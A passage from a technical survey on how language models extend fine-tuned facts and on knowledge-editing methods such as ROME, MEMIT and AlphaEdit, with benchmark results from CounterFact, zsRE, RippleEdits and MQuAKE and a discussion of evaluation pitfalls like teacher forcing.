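The effect was weaker in larger models trained on the same data. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that larger models memorise the separate facts quickly and have less need to learn the groups. The experiments covered only eight entities and models of at most 7 billion weights, which is too little evidence to conclude that the largest models generalise less.

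### Brazilians who code in Assembly

In the emblem experiments, the new answers follow a division that exists in the real world. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, tested whether a model also extends an association between two unrelated facts. They invented 100 people in five groups of 20. Everyone in a group shared the same pair of facts, such as being born in Brazil and coding in Assembly, a programming language. They trained the model on the first fact for all 20 people in each group but on the second for only four, then asked it for the second fact about the other 16.

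In one set of pairs, people who live in a city speak its real language, so the model could use what it already knew. A second set gave each city a wrong language, and three more joined unrelated facts. The table shows the right answer's mean rank among ten candidates, the five first facts and the five second facts, where 0 is best:

| Model | City and real language | City and wrong language | Country and code | Profession and colour | Sport and music |
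|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

A model that had learned only that "codes in" calls for a programming language, and ignored the person, would average 2.0. This is a stricter baseline than random guessing among ten candidates, which gives 4.5. Of the 20 results for wrong or unrelated pairs, 17 are below 2.0 and ten are below 1. The models therefore usually extended the arbitrary associations, from only four examples each, though some scores are barely below 2.0. The scores are also somewhat optimistic, because Huang and colleagues tried six learning rates and reported the one with the best test result.

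The models extended the real pairs more readily than the arbitrary ones. Prior knowledge could explain this, since they already knew which language people in Paris speak but had never seen a rule that links Brazil to Assembly, so the result doesn't show that they are sensitive to causes. A test to separate the two explanations would need a link that makes causal sense but is new to the model.

Huang and colleagues call the arbitrary answers hallucinations. But in the training data, all four people born in Brazil whose programming language was known used Assembly, so guessing Assembly for another person born in Brazil fits all the relevant evidence there. The guess is wrong only if the pattern doesn't hold for other people, and the training data can't show whether it does.

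In a test with 500 real people, the researchers paired ten birthplaces with ten sports and gave the sport for only half of the people. The correct sport's mean rank ranged from 0.68 to 3.30, compared with 4.5 for a model that knew to name a sport but ignored the person. Llama's mean rank of 2.29 has a standard error of 4.26, so it is too uncertain to count.

### Filling in the missing fact

Huang and colleagues explain the result with a transformer that has a single attention layer. A simplified version needs only two people. The rows below stand for a person whose two facts both appeared in training and a person whose second fact is missing, and the columns stand for Brazil and Assembly:

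$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & x \end{pmatrix}$$

Training fixes three entries and leaves $x$ free. A transformer stores such a table as a product of two matrices, and gradient descent then tends towards a small nuclear norm, as in the identity bridge for reversed facts. The norm is again smallest at $x = 1$, so the model answers "Assembly" for the second person.

If the model instead stores the table as one matrix, gradient descent favours a small Frobenius norm, here $\sqrt{3 + x^2}$. This is smallest at $x = 0$, so the model learns nothing about the missing fact. Both versions can represent the same tables. When Huang and colleagues trained them, both learned the training facts perfectly, but only the two-matrix version inferred the missing ones.

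For the full one-layer model, they prove a lower bound on the right answer's lead over any other answer when the fact is missing. If trained facts have a lead of at least 1, then under some regularity conditions

$$\text{lead} \ge \min\left\{\sqrt{\frac{m_{\text{train}}}{m_{\text{test}}}},\ 1\right\}$$

where $m_{\text{train}}$ and $m_{\text{test}}$ are the numbers of people in a group with and without the second fact in training. With 4 and 16 people, the lead is at least 0.5. The bound contains nothing about whether one fact causes the other, which is why the theory predicts both kinds of inference. But it also leaves out what a model knows before fine-tuning, so it cannot explain why the real languages were easier.

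### Shanghai and Indianapolis

A model can also bring a bad association with it from pretraining. Peng, An and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Correlation in LM's Compositional Generalization and Hallucination*, compared a model's scores for the next word after "X lives in the city of" with its scores after "X lives in the country of". For many different words X, one set of scores roughly predicts the other:

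$$\ell_{\text{country}}(X) \approx W\,\ell_{\text{city}}(X) + b$$

After the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on the city where someone lives, the model also gave the right country in 54% of cases, against less than 1% by chance. It answered China for Shanghai but India for Indianapolis. The matrix $W$ shows which countries become more likely when a city does. In it, Indianapolis has a weight of 0.15 for India and −0.05 for the USA, probably because "Indianapolis" looks like "India".

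A strong relationship between two sets of scores therefore doesn't guarantee correct answers. The scores for "X+1=" predict those for "X+2=" very well, but mainly because the model favours the same number in both. After the model learned an answer to the first, it never gave the right answer to the second.

Peng and colleagues can estimate $W$ before fine-tuning, so a developer could use it to look for likely errors, though it would miss some. For example, Helsinki had a high weight for Finland, but the model answered Sweden, which was more probable to begin with.

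### Confident guesses from surnames

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied how such guesses affect a model's confidence. They invented 20,000 people and chose each person's attributes based on surname with probability $\rho$ and at random otherwise. As $\rho$ rose, methods that detect made-up answers from low confidence or from the model's internal vectors became much less accurate. Models trained to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also did so less often, and increasing their size from 100 million to 1 billion weights did not help.

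Wang and colleagues found a related pattern on real questions in four larger models, including GPT-5. The models were more confident when the names in the question and the answer often appeared in the same Wikipedia articles, even if the answer was wrong.

Some of this confidence is justified. At $\rho = 0.9$, the surname alone gives the right attribute for at least 90% of people, so a model that guesses from the surname will usually be right. But the model has no information about whether a person absent from its training data is an exception.

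## How knowledge editing installs a false fact and checks it

Knowledge editing is meant to change a fact without the side effects of ordinary fine-tuning. For example, a model fine-tuned to say that Richard Dawkins wrote *Misery* may also say that he wrote *Carrie*. The practical use of knowledge editing is to correct errors and update old facts, but researchers often test it by installing false ones.

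Researchers install false facts because a correct answer after a true edit proves little, since the model may have known it already. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an edit that places the Louvre in Rome. If the model then says the Louvre is in Rome, the answer almost certainly comes from the edit. False answers also make the test harder. Earlier tests often installed answers to which the model already gave a high probability, so Meng and colleagues built CounterFact from false answers that usually start out less probable than the true ones.

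### CounterFact and zsRE

CounterFact has 21,919 records. Each contains one false statement to install, two reworded prompts and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects. These neighbours share the edited subject's true answer. If the edit moves the Eiffel Tower out of Paris, they might include the Louvre. If it changes the author of *Misery*, they would be other books by Stephen King. Meng and colleagues chose such neighbours because their internal vectors should be close to the edited subject's, so their answers are the most likely to change by accident. The later results on key overlap support that choice.

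The other common dataset, zsRE, began as a test of reading comprehension. *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (Levy, Seo and colleagues, 2017) collected natural questions for each kind of relation, and editing researchers later reused them. Most of the questions had no rewordings, so *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2021) produced some by translating the questions into German and back. It kept a rewording only if the model answered it the same way as the original question, which probably makes the test easier.

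The edits in zsRE install correct answers, and GPT-2 XL already got 22.2% of them right before any edit. Each record also includes an unrelated question whose answer should stay the same. Because this question is chosen at random, it rarely concerns a subject that the edit is likely to disturb.

### The three standard tests

Let $a$ be the true answer, $a^*$ the edit target, and $P'$ the probabilities that the edited model gives. On CounterFact, each test is the share of prompts for which an inequality holds:

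$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Efficacy:}\quad & P'(a^* \mid \text{edited prompt}) > P'(a \mid \text{edited prompt})\\
\text{Generalisation:}\quad & P'(a^* \mid \text{reworded prompt}) > P'(a \mid \text{reworded prompt})\\
\text{Specificity:}\quad & P'(a \mid \text{neighbour's prompt}) > P'(a^* \mid \text{neighbour's prompt})
\end{aligned}$$

For the false fact about *Misery*, the tests look like this:

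| Test | Prompt | The model passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Misery was written by | Dawkins is more probable than King |
| Generalisation | The author of Misery is | Dawkins is more probable than King |
| Specificity | Carrie was written by | King is more probable than Dawkins |

Some papers call efficacy "reliability" and specificity "locality". Meng and colleagues combine the three scores in a harmonic mean, $3/(1/E + 1/G + 1/S)$, which is low if any of them is low. On zsRE, they instead check whether the expected answer is the most probable of all.

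The CounterFact tests compare only two answers. Suppose an edited model completes "Carrie was written by" with Peter Straub at 0.30, King at 0.05 and Dawkins at 0.04 (invented numbers). It passes the specificity test because King is more probable than Dawkins, even though its most probable answer, Straub, is wrong. The tests also don't check consequences of the edit, such as the citizenship of the author of *Misery*.

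### From fine-tuning to AlphaEdit

The simplest editing method is to fine-tune the model on the new fact alone. Meng and colleagues trained a single MLP matrix in one layer to lower $-\ln P(a^* \mid p)$, where $p$ is the edited prompt and $a^*$ is the new answer. They stopped when this loss reached 0.03, a probability of 97%. Constrained fine-tuning keeps each weight within a small distance $\epsilon$ of its original value by moving any weight that passes this limit back to it after each step.

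Their own method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), calculates the weight change with a formula. It treats the second matrix $W$ of one middle-layer MLP as an associative memory. The key is the matrix's input at the subject's last token, and the value is its output there. ROME has three steps:

1. **Find the key.** Run the model on short random texts $x_j$ that end in the subject $s$, here "Misery", and average the matrix's inputs:
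$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$
2. **Find the value.** Search for an output vector $z$ that makes the model complete the prompt with "Richard Dawkins":
$$v_* = \arg\min_z \left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\ln P_z(a^* \mid x_j + p) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p')\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid p')\big)\right]$$
Here $P_z$ is the model with $z$ in place of the matrix's output. The second term limits changes to the completion of $p'$, "Misery is a", so that *Misery* remains a novel.
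3. **Update the matrix.**
$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The matrix $C = KK^\top$ summarises the keys already in use, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia text. Multiplying $W'$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, so the new fact is in place. For another subject with key $k_h$, the output changes by

$$(v_* - Wk_*)\cdot\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_h}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

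The fraction measures key overlap, but $C^{-1}$ gives less weight to directions that many keys share. Suppose the layer holds only two keys, (3, 1) for *Misery* and (3, −1) for *Carrie*. Without $C$, *Carrie* would receive 0.8 of the change meant for *Misery*. With $C$, it receives none, because $C^{-1}$ gives less weight to the large first component, which the keys share, than to the second, where they differ. A real layer holds far more keys than it has dimensions, so it can't separate them all this well.

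ROME changes one fact in one direction. Meng and colleagues note that the reversed statement needs a second edit.

When researchers apply ROME to many facts in a row, the damage adds up. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, saw it decline in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, from 32 edits onwards. Their extension, MEMIT, calculates one update for a whole batch:

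$$\Delta = RK_1^\top\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}, \qquad R = V_1 - WK_1$$

The columns of $K_1$ and $V_1$ are the new facts' keys and values, so $R$ measures how far the layer's current outputs are from the desired ones. $C_0$ represents the old keys. Scaling it up protects old knowledge better but makes the new facts fit less well. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). The first layer supplies a sixth of the change, the next a fifth of what remains, and so on, so each contributes about equally.

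Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, try to avoid this trade-off between old and new facts. They collect the keys $K_0$ of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and look for directions that these keys hardly use. A projection matrix $P$ then removes every other direction from the update, which gives

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

for any $\Delta$, up to a small error from the directions that the old keys use slightly. The update itself resembles MEMIT's:

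$$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = RK_1^\top P\,(K_pK_p^\top P + K_1K_1^\top P + I)^{-1}$$

where $K_p$ contains the keys of earlier edits. In the running example, the edit can act only through the part of the *Misery* key that the 100,000 facts hardly use. If the *Carrie* key shares some of that part, the answer for *Carrie* can still change.

After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit scored 98.9% on efficacy and 94.2% on generalisation, while MEMIT scored about 65% on both. But AlphaEdit's specificity was 67.9%, down from 89.5% in the unedited model. Its mathematical guarantee covers the sampled facts and evidently leaves out many neighbouring facts.

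### The 2022 comparison

Meng and colleagues compared ROME with fine-tuning on 7,500 CounterFact records, using GPT-2 XL:

| Editor | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% | 30.5 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% | 65.1 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% | 66.9 |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% | 89.2 |

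Plain fine-tuning spread the new answer to most neighbours, and constrained fine-tuning often failed when the prompt changed. On the larger GPT-J, plain fine-tuning's specificity fell to 10.3%. The zsRE test barely detected this spread, as the plainly fine-tuned GPT-2 XL scored 23.2% on the test's unrelated questions, compared with 24.2% for the original model.

The researchers also had the models write freely after an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. The model edited with ROME wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine, while the one edited with constrained fine-tuning still wrote that he discovered radium. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from the two methods and more often judged ROME's text consistent with the inserted fact, but found it somewhat less fluent, a difference that had not shown up in the automatic scores.

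### When the edited sentence is in the prompt

The specificity test asks about *Carrie* in isolation. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues put the edited sentence in front, as in "Misery was written by Richard Dawkins. Carrie was written by". They call this version of the dataset CounterFact+. Specificity in GPT-J changed as follows:

| Editor | Neighbour alone | After the edited sentence |
|---|---|---|
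| None | 83% | 63% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 79% | 54% |
| ROME | 79% | 33% |
| MEMIT | 82% | 40% |

Even the unedited model lost 20 points, so reading the false answer in the prompt is enough to make that answer more probable. But ROME lost 46 points and MEMIT lost 42. In GPT-2 XL, ROME's score fell from 76% to 14%. Constrained fine-tuning, which had looked no better than ROME or MEMIT, now scored higher than both.

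The false fact can also leak into prompts about unrelated subjects. After ROME edited a smaller GPT-2 to place the Louvre in Rome, the model also produced "Rome" when a prompt mentioned the Louvre and then continued "Obama was born in". Mentioning the Louvre also made related words such as "Vatican" more probable. Comparing only "Paris" with "Rome" cannot detect this wider change, so the researchers added a score that compares all next-word probabilities before and after the edit.

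The way the model recalls facts may explain the leak. ROME writes the new answer into the vector at "Misery", and if that word is in the prompt, the last token of a question about *Carrie* can also draw on that vector. The installed fact is also far stronger than an ordinary one. In Meng and colleagues' test, the unedited GPT-2 XL gave the true answer a probability that was on average 4.8 percentage points higher than the false one's. After ROME, the false answer led by 97.9 points. Strength can't be the whole explanation, since constrained fine-tuning produced a lead of 91.5 points. Its edits carried over to fewer reworded prompts, so they may depend more on the exact wording of the question.

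### When the model must write the answer itself

A broader re-evaluation, *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), cast doubt even on the efficacy scores. It used six methods to correct Llama 2's wrong answers, one at a time. Earlier papers had reported success rates of about 96%, but when the edited model had to answer as it would in ordinary use, it was right 38.5% of the time.

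Much of the earlier work had used teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct beginning of the answer before it predicts each further token. In ordinary use, the model continues from its own words:

$$\text{teacher forcing: } \hat y_j = \arg\max_v P(v \mid x, y^*_{<j}) \qquad \text{free generation: } \hat y_j = \arg\max_v P(v \mid x, \hat y_{<j})$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y^*$ the expected answer and $\hat y$ the model's own. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that the test can join the question to the expected answer and read all the model's predictions in a single pass, a method called teacher forcing. Suppose the expected answer to a question about *Misery* is "Richard Dawkins", but the edited model would begin with "Stephen". Teacher forcing marks that token wrong but still supplies "Richard", and the model then predicts "Dawkins",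 which is marked correct. The model scores 50%, even though it would never have written "Richard Dawkins" on its own.

Yang and colleagues isolated this and three other choices on Llama 3 8B, using 3,000 questions from their own dataset. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it:

| Test condition | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% |
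| An instruction precedes the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% |
| The model generates freely | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% |
| A judge model replaces token matching | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% |
| The answer may run past the target's length | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% |

Using the same prompt for the edit and the test hid how much the new answer depended on the wording. Teacher forcing hid wrong first words, and token matching gave partial credit for wrong answers. Scores dropped most when the researchers stopped cutting the output to the length of the expected answer. One edited model gave the correct answer, Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen, then repeated the name over and over. Another answered "April 1st", then added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd".

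A model that repeats "Richard Dawkins" endlessly is of little use, but it has learned the association, so part of the drop measures a failure to stop generating text. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) points out that most edit targets are shorter than five tokens, while realistic tests often let the model write 512 tokens.

The average of 38.5% also includes two methods that keep edits in added memory, and these did especially badly. On CounterFact, ROME still succeeded for 84 to 88% of single false facts under the realistic conditions, depending on the model. With reworded prompts, its success rate fell to between 42 and 49%.

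Free generation has not fully replaced teacher forcing. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) uses free generation as a core measure, but *KLOD* (2026) still uses teacher forcing for its main scores and adds free generation as a check that leaves out neighbouring subjects.

The choice matters even more for models that reason before they answer, because teacher forcing skips the reasoning. *CRANE* (2026) describes an edit meant to make a model that handles images identify a picture of the central library of UNAM, Mexico's national university, as Brasenose College, Oxford. Under teacher forcing, the model predicted the new answer almost perfectly. When it could write freely, it recognized the library in its reasoning, rejected the edit and gave the true answer.

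### Scores near 50%

The CounterFact tests have another weakness after many edits. Each test compares two answers, so a model that no longer prefers either one scores about 50% on all three. An unedited model scores lower overall, because it should fail the efficacy test.

In the MEMIT paper, after 10,000 edits to GPT-J, ROME scored 50.2% on efficacy, 50.4% on generalisation and 50.2% on specificity. Its combined score was 50.3, more than double the unedited model's 22.4, even though its edits were no better than chance. MEMIT scored 98.9%, 88.6% and 73.7% on the same three measures. A fine-tuned model reached 99.4% on efficacy, but Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues report that it could no longer generate usable text.

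AlphaEdit may have a similar problem. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) closely reproduced its three main scores after 2,000 edits, but the edited models wrote incoherent text. Correcting a suspected fault in the text-generation code seemed to fix the output of the unedited models but not of the edited ones. Suresh and Hariharan could not rule out a remaining fault, so the edits may not have caused the incoherence.

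Suresh and Hariharan also found limits that the original paper had not tested. Efficacy reached only 45% in Gemma 2 2B, perhaps because that model rescales the MLP's output after the point where AlphaEdit changes it. In a longer test, all four models scored between 46% and 52% on every measure after 5,000 edits, but GPT-J's efficacy was back up to 97.8% at 10,000 edits. Lasting damage to the weights would not explain this recovery, and they leave open whether it is real or an evaluation error.

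### Fine-tuning as a badly run baseline

For years, editing papers cited the poor results of fine-tuning as a reason to develop special methods. Gangadhar and Stratos (2024), in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, found that fine-tuning could match or beat those methods on both datasets with two small changes. They computed the loss only on the answer, and they added reworded prompts and unedited facts to the training data. For *Misery*, the additions might include "The author of Misery is Richard Dawkins" and "Carrie was written by Stephen King". The second is the kind of fact that the specificity test checks, and fine-tuning on the edit alone never includes such facts.

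Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, identified a different problem, which affects long series of edits. In the usual baseline, the model trained on each fact until it had learned it, then moved to the next without returning to earlier ones. When the researchers divided 1,000 zsRE facts into five groups and trained Llama 3 8B this way, it ended with 96% success on the last group and 51% on the first. When they passed through the whole set several times, as in ordinary fine-tuning, it ended with at least 97% success on every group.

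One widely used baseline had a simpler fault. It trained only on the last token of the answer, so in the running example it would learn "Dawkins" but not "Richard". If the model then had to write the whole answer, it would probably still begin with "Stephen". This baseline scored close to zero under free generation, whatever the order of training.

The researchers combined the normal training order with larger batches and trained only one well-chosen part of the model. They then made 3,000 edits to Llama 3 8B and tested them by free generation:

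| Editor | zsRE, edited prompt | zsRE, reworded | CounterFact, edited prompt | CounterFact, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 26.2% | 23.3% | 71.9% | 48.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5% | 40.6% | 94.3% | 39.9% |
| Corrected fine-tuning | 99.0% | 75.8% | 99.7% | 33.2% |

Fine-tuning also left the model's average score on five standard tests of general ability at about 57%. The method still worked for 100,000 zsRE edits to a model with 72 billion weights, which recalled 99.8% of the new answers, and 57.6% when the questions were reworded.

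Fine-tuning's weak point is the reworded prompts in CounterFact, many of which put irrelevant text before the question. MEMIT and AlphaEdit account for this by adding random text when calculating an edit. Yang and colleagues report that fine-tuning overtakes both when it also uses random text. *KLOD* measured 53% for their method on such prompts after 3,000 edits, so the method's result depends considerably on the set-up.

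These findings overturn the view that fine-tuning cannot install thousands of facts, but they do less to address Meng and colleagues' original objection, which concerned single edits and neighbouring subjects. The main comparison by Yang, Tang and colleagues measures general abilities and does not test neighbouring subjects, so a model could do well on it and still say that Dawkins wrote *Carrie*. In Llama 3 8B, their method also places the new facts in layer 22 of 32. Feng and colleagues found that facts stored only in late layers were of little use as the first step of a two-hop question, so a model that recalls a book's false author almost perfectly may still give the wrong answer when asked for the citizenship of the book's author.

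## How editing studies test the consequences of a false fact

After an edit, a model may name Richard Dawkins as the author of *Misery* however the question is worded, yet still say that the author of *Misery* is American, although Dawkins is British. The standard editing tests don't detect this because they cover only the edited fact and neighbouring subjects. Two benchmarks from 2023, RippleEdits and MQuAKE, test whether a model's other answers change as the edit implies. Their first scores come from models that are long out of date, but researchers still use both sets of questions.

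### Six tests around one edit

Cohen and colleagues define the ripple effect of an edit as all the other facts that a model must add, change or drop to match the world after the edit. Some edits have large ripple effects. Moving Rome to France would also change the country of the Colosseum and the language people speak in Rome, while giving the musician Prince a new sibling changes much less. RippleEdits covers only facts within two steps of the edited subject or its answer. The table shows its six tests for a false edit that makes a man named Nicholas Carminowe a sibling of Prince:

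| Test | What it checks | Expected after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Facts that follow by a rule | Carminowe's sibling is Prince |
| Compositionality I | The edit as the first of two facts | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | The edit as the second of two facts | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe |
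| Subject aliasing | Other names for the subject | Prince Roger Nelson's sibling is Carminowe |
| Preservation | Other correct answers | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Unaffected relations | Prince's mother is the same as before |

For *Misery*, the questions about the author's citizenship and about Annie Wilkes test the two kinds of composition. The logical test in the table is also a reversed question, and models often fail such questions for reasons unrelated to editing.

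Cohen and colleagues generated the questions from Wikidata in four steps:

1. They sampled 2,000 recently added facts, 1,000 facts about subjects of all levels of popularity, and 1,000 about subjects with heavily viewed Wikipedia pages.
2. They kept the recent facts as true edits and gave the others a false answer of the same type.
3. For each of 54 relations, they listed by hand the relations that depend on it and wrote rules for the new answers. A new mother, for example, also means new aunts and uncles. Relations that were not on the list supplied the specificity tests.
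4. They turned the triples into text with handwritten templates, which gave 19 to 27 questions per edit on average.

The score counts only successful edits, and only questions whose supporting facts the model could already recall. A low score therefore means the model failed to use a fact it could recall.

The table gives the accuracy of GPT-2 XL, averaged over the three groups of facts. MEND is an editing method that trains a second network to turn ordinary fine-tuning gradients into more local weight changes.

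| Editor | Logical generalisation | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 39.1% | 17.0% | 13.6% | 34.4% |
| ROME | 26.5% | 37.9% | 37.7% | 37.6% |
| MEMIT | 29.0% | 35.3% | 39.1% | 39.1% |

Models usually answered correctly when a question used another name for the subject, with at least 86.8% correct in every set-up. Scores on the logical tests were lower for popular subjects. With GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8% on these tests when the subjects were of mixed popularity and 5.5% when they were popular, perhaps because a well-known subject has many more related facts to update.

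Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked much better than changing the weights. With LLaMA, a model with 7 billion weights, the prompt method scored 29 points higher than ROME on average. On popular subjects, its accuracy was 57.2% for logical generalisation and 78.0% for unaffected relations, compared with 22.0% and 20.6% for ROME.

Cohen and colleagues also read 200 wrong answers from each set-up. LLaMA edited with ROME gave the old answer in only 20.5% of them. Another 45% were refusals, such as "unknown", and the rest named something else or were unrelated text. When LLaMA was given the fact in the prompt instead, 71% of its wrong answers were refusals.

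### Chains of two to four facts

MQuAKE tests longer chains. In a chain $(s_1, r_1, o_1), \dots, (s_n, r_n, o_n)$, the answer of each fact is the subject of the next, so $o_i = s_{i+1}$. The question names only $s_1$ and the relations, and the model must give $o_n$. One question asks in which city the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters:

| Step | Before the edits | After the edits |
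|---|---|---|
| Creator of WALL-E | Andrew Stanton | James Watt (edited) |
| Employer of the creator | Pixar | University of Glasgow |
| City of the employer's headquarters | Emeryville | Beijing (edited) |

The model has to supply the middle fact, about Watt's employer, from what it already knows.

If a question relies on a chain of facts, a false answer drawn at random can leave it without an answer, for instance if the edit names a new creator whose employer Wikidata doesn't list. Zhong and colleagues therefore drew each false answer from those that occur with the same relation, followed the chain, and kept the edit only if the chain led to an answer different from the original one. They also dropped every chain that contained an unedited fact GPT-J could not recall. ChatGPT then wrote three versions of each question, and a model passes if it answers any of them correctly.

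They edited GPT-J for one question at a time, with up to four edits each:

| Editor | Edited facts recalled | All facts in the chain recalled | Multi-hop question | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100.0% | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 46.9% | 26.5% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| MEND | 73.2% | 60.4% | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 84.6% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 91.3% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

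The unedited model answered only 40.5% of the questions despite recalling every fact. If the edited facts were as usable as the old ones, MEMIT should have scored about 37% (0.913 × 40.5%), but it scored 7.0%. Written reasoning helped less than one might expect, but GPT-J is weak at reasoning, and written reasoning did not help the unedited model either.

Zhong and colleagues proposed a method, MeLLo, that leaves the model's weights unchanged. It keeps the edits in a searchable list, has the model split the question into steps, and checks each intermediate answer against the closest edit. With MeLLo, GPT-J scored 38.9% and GPT-3.5 scored 52.1%. When the list held the edits for 3,000 questions at once, GPT-3.5's score fell to 30.9%.

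Later models do better still when they can read the new fact. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *RIPPLECOT*, placed it in the prompt with five worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. In one of the paper's worked examples, the new fact is that Dawkins wrote *Misery*, and the author's nationality is given as "British". On MQuAKE, GPT-4o scored 87.9% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 85.2%, compared with 79.1% and 75.8% when the prompt only told them to think step by step. The worked examples for these main results also came from MQuAKE, which probably helped.

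### Answering "Richard Dawkins" when asked for a citizenship

An edited model often answers such questions with the edit target itself, instead of the requested fact about the target. *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model edited to say that Steve Jobs founded Microsoft. Asked which college the founder of Microsoft attended, it answers "Steve Jobs". The same mistake for *Misery* would be to give "Richard Dawkins" as the author's citizenship. Shi's fine-tuned models also made this kind of error when they were asked for the head of state of a person's new country and named the country.

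Zhang and colleagues call this editing overfit. Their main measure is the share of questions on which the right answer $a_q$ is more probable than the edit target $a^*$:

$$\text{EOS} = \mathbb{E}_q\big[\mathbf{1}[P(a_q \mid q) > P(a^* \mid q)]\big]$$

A high score is good, since $a^*$ is never a sensible answer to these questions. They report it alongside the average probability of each answer. On multi-hop questions, GPT-J gave these results:

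| Editor | Edit target | Right answer | Old answer | Right answer beats edit target | Right answer beats old answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 5.2% | 12.6% | 94.2% | 30.7% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 42.5% | 8.9% | 8.4% | 25.6% | 73.5% |
| ROME | 41.0% | 18.0% | 3.7% | 34.9% | 80.9% |
| MEMIT | 25.8% | 18.5% | 5.8% | 50.5% | 75.7% |

ROME more than tripled the probability of the right answer, which then usually became more likely than the old one. So the edit affected the second step to some extent, but the edit target became even more likely than the right answer. The pattern was milder in Llama 2 7B, where ROME raised the probability of the edit target from 1.8% to 21.7%, slightly below the right answer at 25.0%.

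The last two columns also show how much a score depends on which answers are compared. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) counts a MQuAKE question as passed if the new answer is more probable than the original one. By that rule, ROME would score 80.9% on Zhang and colleagues' questions, although the edit target was more probable than the right answer on about two thirds of them. Such scores are not comparable with MQuAKE's original accuracy, which requires the model to produce the answer.

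Zhang and colleagues blame the training objective, which rewards the model only for producing the edit target after the edited prompt. A model can satisfy it by learning to say "Steve Jobs" whenever "Microsoft" and a word like "founder" appear. With ROME, the subject alone is often enough. On questions about other properties of the edited subject, such as when Microsoft was founded, the average probability of the edit target in GPT-J rose from 0.6% to 54.2%. On questions about other subjects, such as who founded Amazon, it rose only to 2.5%. This difference makes sense because ROME writes the new answer into the vector at the subject's name. CounterFact's specificity test includes only questions about other subjects, so ROME does well on it.

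Adding reworded versions of the edited fact to MEMIT's training made the overfitting worse. Adding other facts about the same subject helped, presumably because the model then had to give different answers about it. The researchers' own remedy trains the edited model to resemble the unedited model when that model has the new fact in its prompt:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{new fact}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{subject vector}} + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{output}}$$

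The first KL term measures how far the edited model's vector at the subject is from the prompted model's, and the second compares their predictions. Combining this method with ROME cut the edit target's probability on multi-hop questions from 41.0% to 11.1%, and the right answer was more probable than the edit target 69.8% of the time. The right answer's probability stayed at about 17%, so the method mainly makes the edit target less likely.

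### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Weight-changing editors still leave a large gap. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, tested several on a corrected set of 3,000 MQuAKE cases:

| Editor | GPT-2 XL, edited fact | GPT-2 XL, multi-hop | GPT-J, edited fact | GPT-J, multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA fine-tuning | 52.9% | 25.6% | 47.6% | 9.8% |
| ROME | 61.5% | 12.5% | 52.5% | 23.2% |
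| AlphaEdit | 48.7% | 9.5% | – | – |
| CaKE | 76.7% | 40.5% | 85.3% | 56.3% |
| MCircKE | 73.9% | 49.0% | 85.2% | 59.3% |

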